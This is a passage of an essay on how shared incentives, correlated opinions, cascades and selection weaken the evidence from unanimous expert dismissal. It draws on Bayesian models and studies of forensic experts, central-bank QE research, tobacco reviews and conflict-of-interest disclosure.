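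Gunn and colleagues then use error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and later tried to pick the culprit out of a line-up. When the culprit was present, 48 per cent failed to identify him. When he was absent, 80 per cent picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six had about a 13 per cent chance of being picked. They add a 1 per cent chance that the police ran the line-up so badly that 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent, and that probability starts to fall after the third witness. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased in this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

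The 1 per cent and the 90 per cent are assumptions, and the model treats every line-up as either fair or badly biased. Still, it shows that even a rare shared fault can matter. The same is true of experts. If the chance of shared pressure is 1 per cent instead of 50 per cent, the ratio for unanimous dismissal peaks at about 50, after six experts, and then declines. With no chance of shared pressure, six dismissals would have a ratio of 729.

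Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. In ordinary capital cases, the Sanhedrin acquitted any defendant whom all 23 judges voted to condemn. The Talmud's reason is that the court had to postpone sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence. But the rule also makes statistical sense. In a model of the court with error rates taken from modern juries, the probability of guilt falls as the vote nears unanimity. The researchers concede that their model ignores the judges' discussions with one another.

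A comparable rule for experts would give more weight to a dismissal when at least one person dissents. Suppose nine experts dismiss an idea and the tenth endorses it. In the shared-pressure model, one endorsement proves there was no pressure, so the nine dismissals regain their full weight. The ratio against the idea then rises from 1.35 with no supporters to about 2,800 with one.

That conclusion is very fragile. Suppose that even when the field is under pressure, each expert has a 10 per cent chance of speaking freely, perhaps because she has retired. The lone endorsement may then come from the one person who was free to give it, and the ratio for nine dismissals and one endorsement is about 1.3. The ratio for ten unanimous dismissals rises to 2.6, because some of the ten were probably free to endorse the idea and none did. An outsider should find out whether a dissenter faced the same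 pressure as everyone else before drawing a conclusion from her view.

The pot example also suggests what happens if pressure depends on the truth. If 80 per cent of the odd workshops were in Britain, endless positive results would push the probability of British origin towards 80 per cent and not 50. Likewise, as unanimous dismissals accumulate, the probability that an idea is good would approach what it would be if we knew only that the field was under pressure. Suppose a field comes under shared pressure 60 per cent of the time when an idea is good and 40 per cent when it is bad. One dismissal still counts against the idea, because it is 1.31 times as likely if the idea is bad as if it is good. For ten dismissals that ratio is about 1.02, and for twenty it is 0.79, which raises a 10 per cent prior to about 12 per cent. A single dismissal counts in an idea's favour only when the two probabilities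 of pressure differ enormously, but unanimous dismissal by a large field can do so when they differ much less.

### Correlated opinions

No real panel of ten experts justifies a ratio of 59,049, even without pressure. Experts read the same papers, learn the same methods and make some of the same mistakes, so their errors overlap. Statisticians usually describe this overlap with a correlation. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) covers sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. It shows that a set of dependent sources is as informative as some smaller number of independent ones, and that each new source can add much less than the one before.

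The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let n experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the cost of a dam. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

while m independent experts would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. If ρ is 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth just under 2. If ρ is 0.2, ten are worth 3.6 and the limit is 5. The result surprised people, so a later note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), offered an intuitive explanation of how much an extra correlated expert adds.

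An outsider could use this formula for ordinary overlap, such as the shared information that *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with, but it is less suitable for shared pressure. In the dam example, extra opinions add almost no evidence, but they never weaken the evidence from earlier ones. In the pressure model they do, because each further dismissal makes it more likely that none of the dismissals was sincere. The correlation formula also assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Pressure pushes everyone in the same direction, and averaging more opinions doesn't remove that bias.

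### Goldman and Coady on counting experts

Philosophers have argued over a more basic question, which is whether a second opinion adds anything at all when its holder depends on the first. Goldman says no, and gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. His proof uses likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim that an idea is bad, X the first expert's dismissal and Y the second's. The ratio for X alone is

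P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

and the ratio for both is that same figure multiplied by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If the second expert is a disciple of the first and dismisses whatever she dismisses, the top and bottom of the extra factor are both 1, so his dismissal adds no evidence. The same is true if he repeats her dismissals 80 per cent of the time, regardless of whether the idea is bad, because the factor is then 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add evidence, the second expert must be more likely to agree with her dismissal when the idea is bad than when it isn't. He might have run his own experiment, or looked for holes in her reasoning and found none.

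Goldman concludes that a novice cannot simply side with the larger group. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not think that a reason to believe them, since he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders. John Pollock suggested to him that people should presume experts' opinions are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that two people in the same field often get their views from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other, and that a novice may well know this.

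David Coady disputes the principle behind all this in the abstract of *When experts disagree* (2006), saying that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Alves and Posselt set out the objection in more detail in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. On their account, Coady thinks that Goldman has no right to hold the probabilities fixed when the second opinion arrives. Someone who hears that a forecaster expects a cold day in Porto Alegre should become more confident in the forecast on learning that sensible people who know her record trust her. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather.

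A small example, again with illustrative numbers, shows that Coady has a point. An outsider thinks an expert is equally likely to be sound or useless. A sound expert rejects 90 per cent of bad ideas and 30 per cent of good ones, while a useless one rejects 60 per cent of both. The expert's dismissal is therefore 1.67 times as likely if the idea is bad as if it is good (0.75/0.45). A colleague who knows nothing about the idea, but a good deal about the expert, would follow her 90 per cent of the time if she were sound and 20 per cent if she were useless. When he follows her, the ratio rises to 2.38.

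But this colleague also passes Goldman's test. He tends to follow sound experts, and dismissals of bad ideas come more often from sound experts, so he is more likely to repeat her dismissal when the idea is bad. Coady's objection therefore doesn't refute Goldman's formula, but it does show that fewer followers count as non-discriminating reflectors than the guru example suggests.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains both sides of the argument with a test of whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. A student in a logic exam peeks at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other. If Chad always copies Beth, his answer was certain once hers was known, so the student really has one opinion against one. If Chad would have copied Beth only after satisfying himself that she was good at logic, and the student did not know whether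 she would satisfy him, his agreement gives the student new evidence.

Suppose the student already knew that Chad had checked Beth's record and been impressed. His high opinion of her would still be a reason to trust her answer, but his copying it would add nothing. Barnett points out that the student would have the same reason if Chad had fallen ill and missed the exam. Likewise, the opinion that Coady's sensible people have of the forecaster is evidence about her whether or not they repeat her forecast.

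Barnett's test is particularly useful for cases of pressure because it doesn't require anyone to influence anyone else. He imagines one person who tells a chicken's sex by its head movements and millions who tell it by its strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person says a bird is female and the millions say it is male, the odds are even. The millions may have discovered their method separately and never met, but their agreement was predictable because they all use the same method. Researchers at ten companies may be in the same position if each company would object to the same idea. Even if the researchers have never spoken to each other, an outsider who could have predicted all ten dismissals from the companies' interests alone learns nothing from hearing them.

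The same test limits how much Coady's argument supports the dismissal rule. A colleague's deference to an expert is evidence that she is good only if he would not have deferred to a bad one. If he would suffer as much for contradicting her as she would for endorsing the idea, he will follow her whether or not she is good. In the example above, the ratio then falls back from 2.38 to 1.67.

### Cascades

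Coady grants that Goldman's principle points towards something true, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people speak in turn, and eventually each has good reason to repeat what earlier speakers said instead of reporting what she privately found.

The experts in the pressure model can produce a long run of dismissals even without pressure. Suppose they all start by giving an idea an even chance, each knows how accurate the others are, and each in turn announces the verdict she thinks more probable. The first two reject the idea. Each rejection is three times as likely if the idea is bad as if it is good, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that it is bad. The third expert privately likes the idea, which counts 7 to 1 in its favour, but that still leaves the odds at 9 to 7 against, so she dismisses it. The fourth expert knows that the third would have dismissed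 the idea either way, so she learns nothing from her and faces the same choice. The same is true of every later expert, so a hundred dismissals in a row are no stronger evidence than the first two.

Even when everyone is sincere and reasonable, the first two experts both dismiss a good idea 9 per cent of the time, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the rest follow them. If the first two are under separate pressures of 0.5 and the others don't know about it, each dismisses a good idea with probability 0.65, and both do so about 42 per cent of the time. Everyone who speaks after them will then dismiss the idea too, even if they are under no pressure themselves, so an outsider who checks the later speakers' funding would find nothing wrong.

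Experts who know about the pressure are harder to mislead. If all of them face it and allow for it, they give each dismissal a ratio of 1.46, and it would take six in a row before an expert who likes the idea went along with the rest. Allowing for the pressure can therefore keep experts sharing their private opinions for longer. Salamon's rule against questioning motives has the opposite effect, because it discourages people from mentioning the pressure.

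### Assumptions that may fail

The model counts silence and open rejection as the same kind of dismissal. If pressured experts keep quiet, and only those who have really rejected the idea speak against it, an open rejection keeps its full ratio of 3 at any pressure below 1. Silence is equally likely whether the idea is good or bad, so its ratio is 1. The figure of 1.46 applies to an outsider who can't or doesn't try to tell the two apart. It therefore helps to record who rejected an idea and who merely didn't mention it, although an expert who wants to please an employer may also reject it openly.

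The calculation also assumes that pressure either decides the expert's answer or has no effect. It would be more realistic to assume that pressure makes mild supporters dismiss an idea but doesn't change what enthusiasts say. Suppose an expert is enthusiastic about 30 per cent of good ideas and 1 per cent of bad ones, and mildly favours another 40 per cent of good ideas and 9 per cent of bad ones. Under this kind of pressure, a dismissal has a ratio of 1.41, close to the earlier figure for q = 0.5. Endorsements become rarer but more informative, with a ratio of 30 instead of 7, because the expert now endorses only the ideas they are enthusiastic about.

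The model also describes an expert who hides her real opinion, but she may instead have come to believe what suits her. The calculation stays the same if this happens with probability q regardless of the idea's merits, because an outsider hears only the dismissal. The remedy is different, however. An anonymous survey would let an expert who is hiding her opinion say what she thinks, but an expert with a motivated belief would give the same answer as in public.

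The dismissals discussed so far came without reasons. An expert's incentives matter much less when she gives an argument that the outsider can check. Pressure might make her look harder for flaws in an idea, but some of the flaws she finds will be real. The ratios in this section work best for refusals, jokes and bare verdicts, and for arguments that only another specialist could follow.

Finally, the calculations for ten experts start from private opinions that the experts form separately. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, shows that such independence doesn't always make agreement more reliable. He examines a published proof that it does, which assumes that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false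 hypotheses. If the groups are instead equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false, agreement among dependent experts is more reliable.

Wright argues that mathematics can't settle the matter without a claim about how the experts actually reason. Two experts who talk may each supply something the other lacks, and together rule out an alternative that neither could rule out alone. Ten identical experts who never talk only check the same evidence ten times. But members of expert commissions can also feel pressure to go along with others because governments value a consensus report, as Wright notes of commissions in Norway and Sweden.

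The pressure model does contain the kind of claim Wright asks for, which is that pressure adds dismissals whether or not the idea is good. In fields where that is true, the low ratios above apply to agreement among experts who share an incentive. The same unanimity could be much stronger evidence if it came from experts spending years testing one another's arguments. An outsider who sees only the verdicts can't tell which kind of field produced them without evidence about how the incentives work in practice.

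## How incentives change what experts say and believe

Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that brings in much of her department's income. A patient asks whether a new pill would work as well, and she says no. She may think the pill works as well but prefer not to say so. She may sincerely doubt that it does, partly because she would hate to think she had operated on people unnecessarily. Her hospital may have hired her because she already preferred surgery to drugs. Or she may never have read the trials, because nobody rewards her for reading them.

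The patient hears the same answer from the surgeon in all four cases. If the surgeon is hiding her opinion, she might reveal it privately to a friend. If she has a motivated belief, a sincere belief shaped by what it suits her to think, she will tell the friend what she told the patient. She will do the same if she got her job through selection, in which hiring, promotion and resignation bias a group even though none of its members has changed their mind. If she never examined the pill, she has no informed opinion to reveal.

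### Hiding an opinion

Experts may misreport what they think even when they want exactly what the listener wants. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend affirmative action. But a policy maker who understands this incentive has little reason to believe her recommendation.

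In Morris's model, the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An adviser receives a signal that is usually right, and reports 0 or 1. She may be honest, meaning she shares the decision maker's aims, or biased, meaning she always wants him to lean towards 1. He acts on her report, learns the truth, revises his opinion of her, and then consults her about a new question.

Suppose, for illustration, that the signal is right 80 per cent of the time and that the decision maker is initially 70 per cent sure that the adviser is honest. If honest advisers report what they see and biased ones always say 1, his opinion changes as follows:

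| Her report | The truth | His new probability that she is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |
| 1 | 0 | 32% |

The 65 per cent comes from Bayes' rule: (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3). An adviser who says 1 therefore damages her reputation even if she is right. Morris proves that this happens whenever the first round of advice carries any information.

On these numbers, an honest adviser who sees a 1 gains by reporting 0 only if the later decision matters about 22 times as much as the present one. That is a demanding condition, but someone who hopes to advise a government for decades might meet it. The adviser in the model cares about her reputation only because she wants to be useful later. For an expert who could also lose a job or a grant, the later decision would not have to matter nearly as much.

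When honest advisers avoid giving a report that looks suspicious, anyone who still gives it, including other honest advisers, looks even more suspicious. If honest advisers care enough about their reputations, the reports carry no information.

In the pressure model, an endorsement kept its full weight because nobody endorsed an idea insincerely. In Morris's model, biased advisers always report 1, so a report of 1 is only about twice as likely when it is true as when it is false. It would be four times as likely if the adviser were known to be honest. This may hurt an unpopular idea in two ways, because its honest supporters keep quiet and its remaining supporters look like cranks.

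Morris builds on an argument by the economist Glenn Loury. The people most faithful to a community's values usually also care most about their standing in it. If the community shuns those who offend its values, faithful members will avoid giving offence, so listeners will reasonably suspect that anyone who does give offence doesn't share the values. But *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that in some circumstances, concern for reputation leads unbiased experts to take the unpopular side deliberately.

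The economist Timur Kuran studies a broader kind of concealment in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants under perceived social pressure. What one person says rarely changes the outcome, so what people say depends largely on how much they value approval and how much they dislike pretending.

People differ in how many others must speak in favour of an idea before they will. Suppose ten researchers all privately favour an idea. One will say so alone, two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, and so on up to nine others. Only the first speaks, so an outsider counts one supporter. If one of the two who needed two others becomes willing to speak after just one, all ten will end up speaking. The number of public supporters can therefore be a very poor guide to the number of private ones.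 Kuran used a similar example to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

Kuran also argues that concealment eventually changes what people think. If nobody states the case for an idea, newcomers never hear it and may sincerely conclude that there is no case for it.

Some evidence suggests that experts behave this way. In 1993, members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that publicity made members conform more but also work more diligently, and judged the gain in diligence to be probably the larger effect.

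Stock analysts have a more direct reason to hide their doubts. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus did better. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

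Those optimists may have been sincere. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2014) tested this in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* by comparing analysts' buy and sell recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Small investors mostly follow the recommendations, while large investors pay more attention to the forecasts. A sincere optimist should be too positive in both. Many analysts instead combined overly positive recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, and did so more often when they had a conflict of interest. This suggests that their recommendations were more positive than their actual views.

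### Motivated belief

In American courts, forensic psychologists often assess how dangerous an offender is, and one side usually pays them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

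Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the deception worked. The experts came from 15 states and took free training in two standard scoring tools. About three weeks later, they returned to score three or four sex offenders for $100 a file. A retired lawyer who claimed to represent one side or the other talked to them for 15 minutes. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that there was no real case.

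One of the tools was a checklist for psychopathy, on which evaluators usually treat a score of 30 or more as a danger sign. In all three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave scores that were, on average, about three points higher than those from the defence's experts. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent. The difference was smaller on the other tool, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement.

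Studies of real trials had already found similar gaps, but lawyers may have hired experts who already agreed with them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that only an experiment can separate this explanation from the possibility that working for one side changes experts' opinions. In this experiment, the experts were assigned to sides at random, so selection cannot account for the gap.

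It's harder to rule out that experts slanted their opinions deliberately, since they might have hoped for more work from the same lawyer. But when the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Those in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. People may deny a bias they know they have, but these answers fit better with experts who sincerely thought they were being objective.

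Being hired by one side biases experts more reliably in some tasks than in others. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people in Germany a summary of a child sexual abuse case. All had training in credibility assessment, and more than half were students. The researchers told each participant that the defence, the prosecution's side or the court had hired them. Participants' ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly, but those on the defence side put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those on the prosecution side did. Half of the participants used a structured method in which they checked each piece of evidence against several rival hypotheses, and this made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier experiments by other researchers. In one of them,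 letters from the opposing sides produced no bias.

Incentives complicate the advice to read an expert's reasons instead of relying on the verdict. Each reason may be sound, but the expert may have given only the reasons that support one side.

Experts can also become attached to a conclusion without anyone paying them to reach it. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covers 30 meta-analyses containing 240 trials. When the experimenters already believed that a therapy was superior, the odds ratio in its favour was 1.31 times as large as in other trials (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Some of this gap may not be due to bias, since people who believe in a therapy may also deliver it better.

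In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) writes that for most of his career he did not think about harmful uses of his research, because AI seemed so far from human abilities and the work was only academic. He now considers this short-sighted, and thinks he also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI.

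Yoshua Bengio told Time that it was very hard psychologically to realise that work he had thought would benefit humanity might be catastrophic. He first used ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and he needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he admits that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry.

Bengio describes both failing to examine the risk and having a reason not to want it to be real. The failure was understandable, because AI was far from human abilities at the time. He is also recalling his own motives, which people are often wrong about. A colleague who remains unworried could explain Bengio's change of mind psychologically too. Bengio presents his experience as a possible clue to why leading AI researchers disagree so strongly about these risks, and he calls for more humility.

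### Selection without corruption

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, 2017) shows that an industry can bias a whole field without corrupting any scientist. The argument assumes only that scientists honestly prefer different methods, some of which happen to favour a company's product, and that the field rewards people who produce a lot of research. The company funds scientists who already use the favourable methods. With more money, those scientists publish more and attract more students, and newcomers copy them.

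Company money can quickly change which methods a field uses, even if every scientist reports results honestly. As a simplified example, suppose half of the laboratories in a field use a method that makes a drug look better than it is, and company funding lets them produce twice as much research as the others. If new laboratories adopt each method in proportion to its share of the output, the favourable method's share of laboratories will rise from 50 per cent to 67 per cent in one generation, 80 per cent in two and 89 per cent in three.

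Holman and Bruner's historical example is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. Researchers who measured success by the reduction in irregular beats found that the drugs worked. A large trial later measured deaths instead. Its 1991 report showed that 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

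Public funding may not solve the problem. Holman and Bruner argue that independent money can even be counterproductive without further restrictions. For instance, a public funder that favours the most productive researchers will often choose those the industry has already made productive.

Experts also choose which jobs to take. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases, and measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9.

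| Would work for | Number | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution, defence or court | 140 | 3.33 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |
| Defence, or defence and court, but not prosecution | 18 | 2.04 |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Prosecution, or prosecution and court, but not defence | 0 | n/a |

The psychologists willing to work for a prosecutor support the death penalty somewhat more on average than the whole sample does (3.33 compared with 3.08), and two thirds of the sample would work for anyone. But lawyers can choose among the willing psychologists, which may add to the bias.

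Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts who evaluate sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to prefer to report scores in ways that convey the lowest possible risk. Defence lawyers may have hired experts who already reported scores this way, as Holman and Bruner's model would predict, or the experts may have adapted to their clients.

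### Never examining the idea

A local incentive can add a cost to the earlier rule that an expert will look at an idea when p × B > c. Suppose that finding out that the idea is good would also cost the expert L, because she would have to quarrel with her employer or admit that her own work was misguided. She will then look only when:

p × (B − L) > c

Suppose an expert needs an hour to look into an idea, and a good idea is worth 100 hours of work to her. If endorsing it would cause her no trouble, looking is worthwhile when the idea has more than a 1 per cent chance of being good. If endorsing it would cause trouble she would work 98 hours to avoid, a good idea is worth only two hours to her, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If she would work 100 hours to avoid the trouble, she will never look, however promising the idea is. She can then truthfully say that she has seen no evidence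 for it, and she doesn't have to deceive herself.

People sometimes avoid inconvenient facts even when they could learn them for free. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let participants choose between two sums of money for themselves. When participants knew that taking the larger sum would hurt another person, 74 per cent gave it up. In another version, they did not know whether it would hurt or help the other person but could find out with a free click, and 44 per cent chose not to. The experiment used small sums in a laboratory, so it shows that the tendency exists but not how strong it is among scientists.

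Employers can also decide what their experts examine. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, asked the heads of research at 54 central banks how their institutions handle research. Of the 24 that answered, 17 said managers at least sometimes assign topics. At 21, managers at least sometimes review papers before publication, and at nine they review every paper. Fabo and colleagues caution that such involvement often improves research, and that their survey does not show it changes the results.

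Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies of industry's influence on what scientists investigate, and concluded that companies can draw research away from the questions that matter most for public health. If nobody funds research on a question, even an honest expert may have no evidence to offer when an outsider asks about it.

### What an anonymous survey can reveal

Anonymity removes the penalty for giving an unwelcome answer, so it should help when experts are hiding their opinions. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time when they answered aloud, but much less often when they wrote their answers privately.

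An anonymous survey does much less to reduce bias from the other three mechanisms, because they affect what experts believe, which people are experts, or what those experts have examined.

| Mechanism | What an anonymous survey would find | What might help more |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an opinion | The expert's real opinion, if she trusts the promise of anonymity | Protecting people who speak openly |
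| Motivated belief | The opinion she gives in public | Having experts judge evidence without knowing which answer suits their side |
| Selection | The real opinions of those who joined and stayed | Finding people who left or never joined |
| Never examining the idea | A guess, or "don't know" | Paying someone to examine it |

Suppose 100 experts have publicly dismissed an idea, and 20 of them say in an anonymous survey that they like it. Those 20 were probably hiding their opinions. But the survey is no evidence that the other 80 examined the idea, or that they would have been in the sample if they had liked it. If the survey finds no hidden supporters, an outsider may reasonably conclude that few experts are deliberately hiding their views, but not that the incentive had no effect.

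An anonymous survey frees honest experts to say unpopular things, but it also lets biased experts exaggerate without risking their reputations. Morris points out that concern for reputation restrains biased advisers, and that their advice helps a listener learn who is biased.

### How large the effects are

Economists at central banks often study their own employers' policies, such as quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds with newly created money to support the economy. Fabo and colleagues collected 54 studies of its effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area. All the papers by central bankers found a statistically significant effect on economic output, compared with half of those by academics. The peak effect averaged 1.57 per cent of output across the studies. Papers written only by central bankers reported peak effects about 0.72 percentage points larger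 on average than those written only by academics, after adjusting for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors.

Central bankers who reported larger estimates also tended to have better careers. Fabo and colleagues followed 33 cases in which a central banker wrote a paper, stayed in central banking and had a career update within five years. The central banker was promoted in 19 cases, demoted in four and stayed at the same rank in ten. An estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist. The sample is small, and the result disappears when the researchers include authors with no career update. They also found no such link for estimates of the effect on inflation.

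The German central bank's leaders, by contrast, openly opposed QE. In papers with authors from that bank, the reported peak effect on output was 0.88 percentage points smaller than in academic papers. This is consistent with researchers leaning towards their managers' views, but only two of the bank's papers covered output.

Selection could explain much of the pattern, as Fabo and colleagues admit. Economists who believe in government intervention may prefer to work for central banks, while sceptics stay in universities. Academics are not a neutral standard either, because journals prefer positive findings, which gives academics a reason to report strong effects.

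Weale and Wieladek (2023) also question the size of the gap, arguing in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* that a few very large estimates distort the comparison. For QE purchases equal to 1 per cent of national income, the gap in peak output effects is 0.16 percentage points with the original method, 0.06 with a method based on medians, and 0.02 with one that reduces the influence of outliers further. Neither of the smaller figures is statistically significant. The finding that central bankers describe QE in more positive language still holds.

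Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, reply that the outliers are competent and influential papers, and that ignoring them would be like studying earthquakes without the big ones. They compared the two groups at 152 points across the range of estimates and found a gap in the same direction at 151 of them, but most of the gaps were not statistically significant.

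The two sides are answering slightly different questions. The gap is small and uncertain for the typical central bank paper, but a few prominent papers with large estimates matter a great deal for what the public hears.

The dispute is also a good test of how to treat experts who have a stake in the answer. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the outlying papers while they worked at the Bank of England, which they disclose, and two of their opponents work at central banks. Readers can't settle the dispute by comparing motives, since both sides have ties to central banks, but they can repeat both calculations with the data that Fabo and colleagues published.

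Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 written by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

These figures allow a rough estimate of q. If reviewers with industry ties would otherwise have called passive smoking harmless as often as the other reviewers did, 13 per cent of the time, q would have to be about 0.93 to raise their rate to 94 per cent. But the industry probably chose many reviewers who already agreed with it, so this estimate reflects that selection as well as pressure on individuals.

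Effects on medical research in general are smaller. The 2017 update of the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, 67 per cent of the sponsored ones would, as if about a third of the unfavourable conclusions had become favourable. The usual checks on study quality did not explain the gap, and sponsored studies did slightly better on one of them, keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment.

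In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace, in computer science departments at four leading North American universities, had received money from large technology companies. This shows that the incentive is common, but not how much it changes the professors' conclusions, which is harder to measure.

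### What follows about a single expert

These averages don't show that any particular expert is biased. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that not every expert in his experiment scored in a biased way. The largest gap between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores on each side follow a bell curve of the same width, someone guessing an expert's side from one score would be right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A high score from a prosecution expert could reflect the lawyer's influence, the expert's usual strictness or a dangerous offender.

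The tobacco reviews support a stronger inference, because reviewers with industry ties reached such different conclusions from those without. Of the 39 reviews that called passive smoking harmless, people with industry ties wrote 29. Independent authors wrote the other ten, so a reader who knew only that a review's author was independent could still have picked one that called passive smoking harmless.

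These mechanisms weaken the evidence in different ways. If an expert is hiding her opinion or has a motivated belief, her own dismissal is weaker evidence, and would be even if she were the only expert in the field. An expert selected for her opinion may have formed it carefully and long before anyone had a reason to influence it, but the outsider hears from her because she holds it. Suppose 50 of 100 qualified applicants think an idea is good, and a company hires ten of those who don't. An outsider who hears those ten sincere dismissals learns nothing about the idea, because the company could have found ten such people even if most of the profession disagreed with them.

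An incentive is therefore a reason to give an expert's verdict less weight, but not to assume that she is lying or that the opposite is true. The size of the reduction depends on evidence about people in her position. The reduction is small for most sponsored medical research and nearly total for the tobacco reviews.

### Whether disclosure corrects the problem

Journals, courts and governments often ask experts to disclose their interests so that readers can take them into account. This works only if readers know how much to adjust for those interests, and if disclosure doesn't change how the expert behaves.

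In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how a conflict of interest, and disclosing it, affect advice. People estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had studied it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high, and in some cases the researchers told the estimators about the conflict of interest. Advisers who gained from high estimates gave inflated advice, and they inflated it more when they knew that the estimators had been warned. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so the warning left them worse off.

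The advisers may have expected people to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate, or they may have felt that people who knew about the conflict of interest could protect themselves. Most experts have more to lose from exaggerating than someone in a short game about coins, so disclosing a conflict may do less harm elsewhere.

Readers can also discount research too much because of who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. When the summary listed a drug company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were when it listed the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as well as poor ones, although a rigorous trial deserves belief whoever pays for it.

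Disclosing conflicts of interest sometimes has no visible effect. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) showed the authors' declared conflicts to some reviewers but not others. The two groups gave the papers nearly identical ratings.

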